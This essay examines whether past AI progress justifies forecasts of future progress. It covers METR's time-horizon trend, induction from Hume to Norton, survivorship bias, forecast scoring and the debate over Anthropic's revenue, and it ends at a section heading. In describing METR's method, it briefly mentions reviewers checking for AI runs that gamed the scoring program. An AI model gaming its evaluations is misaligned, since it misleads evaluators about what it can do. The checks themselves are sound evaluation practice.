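# Extrapolating from past improvement to future AI progress: induction, survivorship bias and the weight of forecasts

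## What is the argument that AI will keep improving because it has improved?

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by fitting a line or curve to past data and extending it forward. Demographers use it for birth rates and energy analysts use it for solar panels, and it is now one of the main ways people forecast artificial intelligence (AI). Ge, Bastani and Bastani note in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that such forecasts already shape both policy and private decisions about education and careers.

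These forecasts are usually about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described their progress in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his long June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, could barely count to five. Four years later, GPT-4 outscored most high-school students on their exams. Progress has not slowed since. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

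People use this history to make two arguments that AI will keep improving. The first extrapolates from the progress itself, and the second relies on the judgment of people who predicted that progress.

### The argument from past improvement

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the first argument is short:

1. Some measure of AI's ability has risen steadily for years.
2. What has risen steadily tends to go on rising.
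3. So the measure will rise further, and it will reach some named level by some date.

Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and wrote that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

Premise 1 is a matter of record once a measure has been chosen. The most popular measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. According to METR (2026), the research organisation that devised the measure, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The trend is fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, although the horizons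 of individual models changed considerably more.

Premise 2 is an induction, an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and philosophers have argued since David Hume about what could justify such a step. Even someone who accepts the premise can't infer from it how fast AI will improve or for how long.

The conclusion also depends on a judgement about where the named level falls on the measure, and a small change in that judgement moves the date. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought this milestone required, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. He estimated the current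 doubling time at four months. On a plain exponential, a time horizon one third as long is reached about 1.6 doublings sooner, or a little over six months. This shift requires no change in the trend, only a different opinion about how long a task an AI must manage before it can replace a programmer.

### Exponential growth, doubling time and the sigmoid

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time is how long it takes to double. If a quantity doubles every T months, then after t months it has multiplied by 2 to the power t/T. For one year:

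- With a doubling time of 7 months, 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3.
- With a doubling time of 3.6 months, 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

The gap between those two rates looks modest over a year but grows much larger over time. If a model starts with a time horizon of five hours, three years at the slower rate would multiply that by about 35, to some 177 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. At the faster rate, the horizon would double exactly ten times in those three years, a factor of 1,024, and reach about two and a half working years.

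On an ordinary chart, an exponential looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply. Forecasters therefore prefer a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. An exponential then becomes a straight line, and its slope gives the growth rate. Aschenbrenner's straight lines are exponentials plotted this way. He counts in "orders of magnitude", or factors of ten, and estimates that computing power for training grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a doubling every seven months.

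No physical quantity can grow like this for ever. People usually picture such growth ending as a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts nearly exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the example of an epidemic. Each patient infects others, so cases multiply until so few people remain uninfected that new cases dwindle.

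The most common sigmoid is the logistic function, σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which rises from near 0 towards 1. When x is very negative, it is almost indistinguishable from the exponential eˣ. The sigmoid is less than 1% lower than the exponential at x = −5, about 12% lower at x = −2, and half as large at x = 0, where the sigmoid is 0.5 and the exponential is 1.

That point, x = 0, is the inflection point, where growth per unit of time stops rising and starts falling. Percentage growth starts slowing long before then, and by the inflection point a logistic curve's percentage growth rate has dropped to half its early value. The curve is then at half its ceiling, so it has at most one doubling left.

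### A weak version and a strong version

"AI will keep improving" can mean that next year's models will be somewhat better than this year's, or that the present rate of improvement will hold for years, until AI matches or passes human beings. People easily move between these claims and then use evidence for the weaker one to support the stronger one.

The weak claim requires only that whatever drives progress doesn't stop at once. It doesn't matter much which curve is the right one, because even a sigmoid keeps rising after its inflection point. A recent trend is good evidence for this sort of forecast, and forecasters are more likely to be wrong about the speed of progress than about whether it continues. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The best measured model then stood at about five hours. The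 long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised that to a median of 24 in case growth had sped up. Within two months a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The new measurement was too noisy to show how far off the forecast was, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but it was enough to show that progress had continued.

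A straight line on a chart is far from enough to support the strong claim, which also needs a reason to think that the causes of the trend will last. Aschenbrenner offered one. He split past progress into growth in computing power, more efficient algorithms, and what he called "unhobbling", meaning fixes such as giving a model tools or letting it reason step by step, and he argued that each would continue to 2027. He also named a way for the forecast to fail. Models had already trained on much of the internet, and he wrote that without some new method to get round the shortage of data, "we'd plateau". His case is better than his slogan because it depends mostly on investment plans and data supplies, which can be checked.

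Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a more recent example of the strong version in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also from the AI Futures Project. They forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They extended several trends, including the quality of AI's research judgement and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. The simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and all the forecasters expect the milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

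The agreement between methods is some evidence, but less than it seems, because two of them use the same self-reported figures for how much AI speeds up staff. The group's recent history is another reason for caution. It estimates that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%. The model predicted too little acceleration, so its error doesn't support the view that progress will stop. But a strong forecast depends on the rate, and a detailed model got the rate wrong within three months.

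### The argument from people who were right

The companion argument swaps the trend for the people who trusted it:

1. Certain people predicted the progress that has since happened.
2. People who predicted well before will probably predict well again.
3. These people now predict a named level by a named date.
4. So that prediction is probably right.

Aschenbrenner also makes this argument. He wrote that others scoffed at the early believers, but "all they did was trust the trendlines", and "they were right".

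The argument's main weakness is survivorship bias, the error of judging only from the cases that remain after others have been filtered out. Someone whose grandmother's refrigerator still runs after fifty years may conclude that manufacturers used to build things to last, forgetting the refrigerators of the same age that were scrapped. Similarly, many people made guesses about AI, and those whom readers still quote are mostly the ones who guessed right. With enough people guessing, some would have been right by luck, so their success alone cannot show that they knew something.

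The remedy is a track record in the full sense: all of a forecaster's past forecasts with their outcomes, misses included.

Selective examples are also unfair to doubters. Aschenbrenner points to sceptics who said that deep learning would never do some particular thing and were soon proved wrong, and concludes that "you should never bet against deep learning". Alexander has a mock hall of fame for people who announced a levelling-off too early. These examples show that doubters can be wrong, but estimating how often they are wrong would also require counting the doubts that proved correct.

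Citing both the trend and the forecasters who predicted it can also count the same evidence twice. If the successful forecasters only extended the trendlines, their success is the same fact as the trend's continuation. Anyone who has already taken the trend into account has little reason to give the forecasters extra weight. Their forecasts would be separate evidence if they had predicted something the trendlines did not show, such as a change of pace.

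### How forecasts are scored

Checking a track record requires forecasts that can turn out wrong. No outcome could disprove "AI may soon transform everything." A forecast can be scored if it gives the probability that a specific event will happen by a specific date.

Cotra put the 80th percentile for the end-of-year horizon at 40 hours, which implies a 20% chance of a higher figure. The standard way to grade such a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

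- If the horizon exceeds 40 hours: (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64
- If it does not: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

Lower scores are better. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25. A confident forecast improves the score a little if it is right and worsens it a lot if it is wrong. For example, a forecast of 99% scores 0.0001 if the event happens and 0.98 if it does not.

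Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. A single event, even a famous success, is therefore almost no evidence of calibration. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without much insight. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones.

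### Who extrapolates and who objects

Aschenbrenner is among those who rely on extrapolation to forecast AI progress. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead call METR's time-horizon trend flawed but still the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. METR fits an exponential curve to its data and, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, rejects a logistic curve because it sees no sign of growth slowing. Alexander thinks continued growth should be the default assumption, and that anyone who predicts a halt should offer a model of why it would happen. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, attributes the habit of underestimating AI to "exponential blindness".

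Critics of this argument accept that AI has improved. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam grants that forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate", but argues that, judging by figures from inside OpenAI and Google, AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than the extrapolated charts imply. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to METR's data and placed its inflection point in June 2025. New models exceeded that curve almost at once, but the researchers' broader point does not depend on it. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible, and hold that data alone cannot rule out either pattern.

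## What could justify projecting past progress into the future

The argument from past improvement rests on the premise that what has risen steadily tends to keep rising. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what could justify such a premise and concluded that nothing could. His examples included bread and gunpowder, but his argument applies equally to AI forecasts.

### Hume's argument and Russell's chicken

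Every loaf of a certain appearance that someone has eaten has nourished them, so they expect the next such loaf to nourish them too. Hume wanted to know what reasoning gets a person from the past loaves to the next one. Leah Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, reconstructs his argument in thirteen numbered steps, which come down to five:

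1. The inference assumes that cases nobody has observed resemble the ones people have observed. Philosophers call this the uniformity principle.
2. An argument for the principle must rely either on pure reasoning, as in mathematics, or on experience.
3. Pure reasoning can't establish it, because pure reasoning proves only what it would be contradictory to deny, and there is no contradiction in the course of nature changing tomorrow.
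4. Experience can't establish it either, because every argument from experience already assumes it.
5. So there is no argument for the principle, and the inference has no justification.

Forecasters tend to run into step 4. Asked why the trend in AI's time horizons should continue, they may answer that people who bet on the trend have done well so far. But that is only more past experience, and the question was whether past experience is a guide to the future. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Bertrand Russell (1912) responded to a general version of this answer, which held that we have experience of the future because what used to be the future keeps becoming the past and has always resembled it. Russell replied that we have experience of "past futures" but none of "future futures".

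In the same chapter, *On Induction*, Russell describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. If the chicken judged only by how often the man had fed it, its evidence that he would feed it again was strongest on its last morning. Russell wrote that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have helped the chicken. In particular, it would have helped to know why the man was feeding it.

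Some philosophers accept the circularity in step 4. They point out that an inductive argument for induction uses the rule it defends but doesn't include it as a premise, and they think this is harmless for a rule so basic that there is nothing deeper to appeal to. But a silly rule can be defended the same way. Henderson describes counterinduction, the rule of expecting the opposite of what has usually happened. Counterinduction has usually failed, so by its own logic it should now start to succeed. In AI forecasting, the equivalent is to argue that so many predictions of a plateau have been wrong that a correct one must be due. Defenders of the circular argument reply that they meant it only to check that our beliefs are consistent, not to persuade a sceptic.

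A more promising response is to claim only that the conclusion is probable. Most large samples closely resemble the population they come from, which is a mathematical theorem, so perhaps what holds for the observed cases probably holds for the rest. Donald Williams and David Stove defended induction this way. As Henderson explains, even defenders of the argument accept that it doesn't apply when there is reason to think the sampling favours some cases over others. A forecaster always has such a reason, because the observed cases all come before the ones being forecast. The years 2019 to 2026, for example, are the first eight years of the period from 2019 to 2035, not a random sample of it.

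Hume's argument gives no reason to distrust AI forecasts in particular. People who predict that AI will stall because earlier technologies stalled, or that electricity will run short because power stations have always taken years to build, are also reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Russell pointed out that without some principle of induction, we have no more reason to expect bread to nourish us than to expect a stone to. A critic who uses Hume's argument to reject forecasts of continued progress therefore also loses every reason to expect progress to slow.

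In practice everyone makes inductions, and people disagree about which ones are good. Henderson gives an example of a bad one. Suppose a person has been under 40 on every birthday so far. That record gives them no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next birthday, and at 39 that expectation would be absurd.

### Grue, and curves that fit equally well

It would be convenient if good inductions differed from bad ones in their logical form. In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a word to show that they don't. John Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, sets out the definitions, which depend on some chosen time t in the future:

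- A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.
- A thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green.

Every emerald examined so far is green and, because it is not yet t, also grue. The rule "all examined emeralds have been X, so all emeralds are X" therefore leads to the conclusions that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue. The first implies that emeralds first examined after t will be green, and the second that they will be blue.

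The same trick works on a growth curve. Let H(t) be the longest time horizon of any AI model t months after some starting date, and H₀ its value at the start. Here are two hypotheses:

- Exponential: H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/7), for as long as anyone cares to look.
- Exponential, then flat: H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/7) until the end of 2027, and constant from then on.

The curves are identical until the end of 2027, so every measurement before then fits both equally well. The odds on two hypotheses after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Here the ratio is 1, so someone who thought the plain exponential five times as probable as its rival before seeing any data should think the same afterwards, and collecting more data in 2027 won't change that.

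Goodman argued that whether a hypothesis mentions a date depends on which words are basic, so the second hypothesis can't be dismissed as contrived just because it mentions one and the first doesn't. If "grue" and "bleen" are basic, then "green" has to be defined with a date, as applying to things that are examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen. Growth curves allow the same reversal. Suppose a quantity "grolts" if it doubles every seven months until the end of 2027 and then stays constant, and "stows" if it stays constant until the end of 2027 and then doubles every seven months. In this vocabulary, the simple hypothesis is that time horizons grolt, and the ordinary exponential is the contrived one, because it has to be described as grolting until the end of 2027 and stowing afterwards.

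These words are ridiculous, but no rule of logic forbids them. Goodman preferred "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have successfully projected it many times. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this solution is inadequate too. Entrenchment doesn't help much with AI, because "exponential" is entrenched among people who forecast computing, but people who study epidemics have used "levelling off" for just as long and with just as much success.

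Norton thinks the puzzle dissolves once we consider facts from outside the definitions. Gems of the same type generally share their physical properties, including colour, and nothing similar is true of grue, so the induction on "green" is a good one. We can choose between the two growth curves in the same way. If nothing in particular will happen at the end of 2027, we have no reason to expect a kink there. But if the factory that makes most of the world's AI chips were due to close that December, the second curve would be the better forecast, even though the past data would be the same.

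### Norton's material theory of induction

In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), Norton had already turned this idea into a general account. He compares two inferences: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Both have the same form, but only the first is the kind found in chemistry textbooks, and the second is unreliable. They differ because chemical elements are generally uniform in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a generic name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

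Norton concludes that a fact about the subject, never the form of the argument, justifies an induction. Such a fact holds only within some domain, so he says that "all induction is local". The fact can also have exceptions. Sulphur, for example, comes in several forms with different melting points, which makes inferences about the melting points of elements a little risky but still useful.

The practical advantage is that the risk of error moves to a specific claim that people can check. Nobody can say how reliable "trends continue" is, because it covers everything from planetary orbits to hemlines. But if someone says that AI will keep improving because companies will keep buying more chips, others can check chip orders and revise the forecast if the orders are smaller than expected. As Norton puts it, learning more about a domain both supplies new evidence and makes better inferences possible.

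Norton (2009), in *A Material Solution to the Problem of Induction*, argues that this also answers Hume's charge that justifying induction is circular. Facts about atoms justify the belief that elements are uniform, and experiments in physics and chemistry justify the belief in those facts. Each fact relies on other facts, so the justification forms a chain instead of a circle, and Norton sees nothing wrong with a chain that retraces how science came to believe things. John Worrall and Thomas Kelly objected that the chain has to start somewhere. The first person to make an induction would have had only particular observations, with no general fact to justify it. Norton replied that there probably never was a first induction, just as there was never a first chicken that hatched from no egg.

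The objection matters less for AI forecasting, because forecasters already have many general facts to start from. *The Facts of the Matter*, a discussion of Norton's theory, makes a more important criticism. It argues that the main controversies about induction depend on judgements about its proper standards and aims, which material facts can't settle. This is often true of arguments about AI, where two people may agree about chip production and still disagree about which of them has to prove their case.

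"AI progress" seems more like wax than the element bismuth, because it is a generic name for the results of several processes, including larger computers, better algorithms and new kinds of training. A fact that justifies projecting one of these into the future doesn't justify projecting the others. Norton notes that before eighteenth-century chemists worked out which substances were elements and which were mixtures, it was hard to know which properties would be the same in every sample. AI forecasters are in a similar position, because they have a list of ingredients but only a rough idea of how each contributes.

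### The argument over Anthropic's revenue

In May 2026, people who expected very powerful AI soon argued with people who did not about whether AI companies' revenue supported that expectation. Revenue is appealing as evidence because it takes little theory to interpret. Customers who use AI every day and pay for it probably know whether it is useful to them. If their spending kept growing at close to its recent rate, AI would make up a large share of the world economy within a decade. On this view, anyone who expects AI to stay economically minor is predicting a sharp slowdown and needs to explain why it would happen.

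The critics answered that a trend explains nothing by itself. They quoted the physicist David Deutsch, who said in a TED talk that anyone predicting that a trend will continue needs a "hard-to-vary account" of what causes it. Without one, he said, "you're being told a wizard did it". A hard-to-vary account, in his sense, is an explanation whose details can't be changed at will to fit whatever happens.

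The critics extended the curve of Anthropic's revenue to show what goes wrong. Annualised revenue grew from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026, a factor of 300 in three years. At that rate, it would reach $9 trillion in 2029 and $2.7 quadrillion in 2032. The whole world now produces about $111 trillion a year. World output would have to grow by about 70% a year, instead of the usual 3% to 4%, just to match Anthropic's revenue by 2032. The trends in world output and Anthropic's revenue are both well established, but they can't both continue.

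Jersey Mike's Subs, an American sandwich chain, served as a second example. Its revenue grew from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025, or about 16% a year. If this growth never stopped, the chain would eventually sell more than the world now produces. This absurd result comes from extending the trend and has nothing to do with what the company sells. The growth is therefore not evidence that Jersey Mike's will invent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, even if only AGI could explain such sales.

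The comparison is weaker than it looks. At 16% a year, the sandwich chain would need about 68 years to reach the world's present output. (Critics miscalculated this as less than 40.) At its average growth rate since 2023, Anthropic would need a little over four. The sandwich forecast therefore extends a three-year trend to more than twenty times its length, while the Anthropic forecast extends one to less than two and a half times its length. Some defenders cited Lindy's rule, on which a trend of unknown lifespan has a median remaining life equal to its present age. But even three more years at the old rate would mean $9 trillion in 2029, and according to a document leaked to journalists, Anthropic itself was projecting around $150 billion.

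A better reply was that AI revenue and sandwich revenue are evidence of different things. Language models earn more as they become able to do more kinds of work, so a model that earned several trillion dollars a year would probably be doing a large share of the world's office work. Defenders who made this reply claimed only that the curve might well continue long enough to reach a level that matters. The link between revenue and capability is a causal claim, and it supplies some of what Deutsch asked for. It explains what high revenue would mean, but leaves open whether the revenue will arrive. A company could also earn a great deal from AI that is very useful for a limited range of tasks.

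Later figures showed that people who expected Anthropic to grow fast were right, as were those who warned against extending its exact growth rate. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) that the company had taken in $17 billion in the third quarter, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Quarterly growth had fallen from about 144% to about 47%. A rate of 47% a quarter still compounds to more than fourfold a year, which is very fast for a company of that size but well below the nearly sevenfold average of the previous three years. At OpenAI, annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026).

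Deutsch's standard is probably too strict. Once chemists knew which substances were elements, they could safely generalize from one sample of an element to others, more than a century before quantum theory explained why elements behave as they do. Norton requires only a fact that makes the inference reliable, which is easier to find than a full explanation.

A trend may also be a better guide to the future than the available explanations of it. People explaining progress usually list the causes they can see and notice that each will run out, but they can't list methods that nobody has invented. On this argument, the real cause is broader, such as the large rewards for finding the next method, and forecasters who focus on particular bottlenecks will keep predicting slowdowns that don't happen. In computer chess, for example, the performance curve shows no obvious slowdown from the "AI winters",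 the periods when funding and interest in AI collapsed.

This is a reasonable argument, and Norton could accept it because it rests on a fact about incentives. But that fact is only a weak justification for extrapolating. Strong incentives make it likely that people will search for a new method when an old one runs out, but they don't guarantee that anyone will find one in time to keep the curve smooth. Spain had strong incentives to keep its economy growing in 2009, yet anyone who projected its earlier growth over the next ten years would have been badly wrong.

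### Which facts could license the AI projection

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, reviews the ways people forecast AGI. Language models drafted most of the text, and human researchers directed and checked it. The report identifies three inputs that carry "genuine predictive signal": trends in computing power, which follow from the economics of hardware; investment, which reflects informed bets by people with money at stake; and scaling laws, which have held up in practice.

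Unlike hardware and investment, a scaling law is a regularity, not a cause of progress, so using one to justify a trend means supporting one induction with another. In its simplest form, the law is E = a · C^(−b), where E is a model's error in predicting text, C is the amount of computation used in training, and a and b are fitted to past models. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation would cut the error by about 11%. The formula has been reliable enough for companies to plan around, but nobody has a formula of similar quality for predicting from that error whether a model can run a software project.

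**Computing power, chips and electricity.** Of all the drivers of AI progress, growth in computing power is the easiest to justify projecting over the next year or two. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so most of the capacity for 2027 already exists or is visibly under construction. Companies also commit to spending in advance. According to Fortune's November article, Anthropic's future commitments total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The long building times also make chips and electricity limits on growth, because a company that finds it needs another large power supply can't get one quickly.

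Beyond the period that orders and construction cover, growth in computing power is only an extrapolation, and sustaining that growth soon becomes expensive. If training computation grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, and chips deliver 40% more computation per dollar each year, spending on the largest training run must rise by a factor of about 2.3 a year. A run that costs $1 billion today would be followed in five years by one that costs about $59 billion. Most of the growth in computation would therefore have to come from higher spending rather than more efficient chips.

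Funding for AI development depends largely on whether people expect AI to keep improving. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit in the second, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. A company in that position relies on future revenue or on investors, who see the same trends in AI progress as everyone else. Sarma and colleagues are right that investors have a lot to lose, which is a reason to take their bets seriously. But if they invest because the trend has held, their investment is poor independent evidence that it will continue. Their money does help sustain the trend while they believe in it, and losing that belief could make a slowdown worse.

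**Algorithms.** A better algorithm gets the same performance from less computation. Forecasters can count chips on order, but they can't count ideas that nobody has had yet, so they project algorithmic progress at its past rate. This driver therefore depends on extrapolation more than any other. The best reason to expect the rate to continue is that a great many well-paid people are looking for improvements. Their experiments also need computing power, so a shortage of chips could slow algorithmic progress as well.

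Reinforcement learning is one way around the shortage of data that Aschenbrenner warned about. The model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts, so the model produces much of its own training material. This works best where a computer can check the result, such as a program that has to pass tests or a mathematical proof. There is good reason to expect further progress on such tasks, but that reason doesn't automatically apply to work that takes a human expert weeks to judge.

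The computation used for reinforcement learning can also grow unusually fast while it is a small share of the total. Suppose it takes up 1% of a company's training computation, and the company increases it tenfold each year while the total grows at Aschenbrenner's rate. After four years reinforcement learning would use the entire budget, and from then on it could grow no faster than the total. A line fitted to those four years would be too steep for the fifth. The curve has a kink, like Goodman's, but here the limit on the budget explains it.

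A model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer before answering. Companies can increase reasoning time quickly because they don't have to train a new model, but users pay for the extra computation with every question. If a person would do a job for $500, few customers will pay $5,000 for a model to do it. Customers can afford more reasoning when computation gets cheaper, so progress from longer reasoning also depends on chips and prices. The extra reasoning also uses machines that could otherwise be used for training.

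AI that speeds up AI research could outweigh these limits. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because METR is an outside evaluator and had access to Anthropic's internal data. However, the estimate covers only one company and one kind of task, and other people can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

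If METR is right, extending the earlier trend would have produced a forecast that was too low. Looking for causes, which is often presented as a sceptic's habit, would have led a forecaster to expect more progress than the trend implied. Predicting whether the acceleration will last also requires extrapolation. For it to last, each new model would have to help researchers more than the one before, and the researchers would need enough computing power to test the additional ideas. Anthropic relied on such expectations in a securities filing in November 2026. It said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

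Sarma and colleagues say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that if AI systems automate more than half of AI research, planners who assume that AGI is far away should revise their assumptions. AI companies are best placed to measure that share, but competition gives them a reason to keep it secret.

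## What exactly has been improving?

Even a well-justified extrapolation only forecasts the quantity being measured. Extending a trend in time horizons predicts the length of software task that a future model will complete half the time. Concluding that this model could replace a programmer or run a research project requires a further premise about how the test relates to the job. When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it wrote that models still couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote assistant's, and that it was unclear how their rapid improvement corresponded to real-world impact.

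### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result, so nobody has to judge whether the work is good. The set that METR used from January 2026 has 228 tasks, which range from looking up a fact to projects of about 30 hours. To get from these tasks to a time horizon, METR does the following:

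1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times and treats it as the task's length.
2. An AI model attempts each task, usually six times. Reviewers check for runs in which it gamed the scoring program. The time the model takes doesn't count.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
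4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The logistic function also serves as a model of growth over time, but here it describes a single AI model, and the horizontal axis is task length:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are p/(1 − p). If β is about 0.7, every doubling in task length halves the odds. A model with even odds on 256-minute tasks then has odds of 2 to 1 at 128 minutes and 4 to 1 at 64 minutes. Odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80% chance of success, so this model has a 50% time horizon of a little over four hours and an 80% time horizon of about one hour.

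A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may still succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More generally, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. A formula like METR's implies about 60% if attempts are independent. Much of what a model can do must therefore depend on something other than task length.

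The human times are also less reliable than they look on the chart. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler calculated that counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such errors mostly shift the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The doubling time could change if METR happened to give the harder tasks to the better professionals, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

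The professionals also start each task without prior context. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who would need much longer than someone who already knew the project. An eight-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do an experienced employee's daily work. Completing many short tasks doesn't give a model a long horizon either, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

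### How changing the tasks changed the trend

The seven-month doubling time, first published in March 2025, came from METR's original task set. In January 2026 METR revised the set. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, and then tested 14 of its 33 models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling time on both sets:

| Models released | Old set (170 tasks) | New set (228 tasks) |
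|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On METR's new set of tasks, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell by a fifth, although the models had not changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The choice of starting year matters even more than the choice of tasks. On either set, a line starting in 2024 gives a doubling time only slightly more than half as long as one starting in 2019.

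In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results on a larger set of tasks, including some that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a human working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. That is about half the original seven months, but at about 110 days it lies between the 89 and 131 days that METR had already found for recent models in January. The new figure supports the view that growth has been faster since 2023, but it isn't evidence of a further jump in 2026.

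METR needed longer tasks because its old set was close to saturation, the point at which the best models solve nearly every task and their scores no longer show which is better. Near saturation, the fitted curve crosses 50% among the longest tasks, where there is little data. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

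Near saturation, even an analyst's small decisions start to matter. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the 50% time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. Such a correction bends the recent end of the trend, the part forecasters most want to extend.

Saturation can mislead people in both directions. If a test stays in use after models have nearly mastered it, scores level off just below 100%, and a sceptic may mistake the test's limit for a limit of AI. If researchers replace it with a harder test, the line keeps rising, but it now combines results from different tests, and its slope depends partly on which new tasks they picked. METR's long trend combines results in this way, because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 never attempted the January set and their points come from the old one. The early part of the line shows whether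 models could do tasks that take people seconds or minutes, and the late part shows whether they could debug complicated systems. Both parts use human time as the unit, but it is a further assumption that a doubling means the same thing in each.

### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

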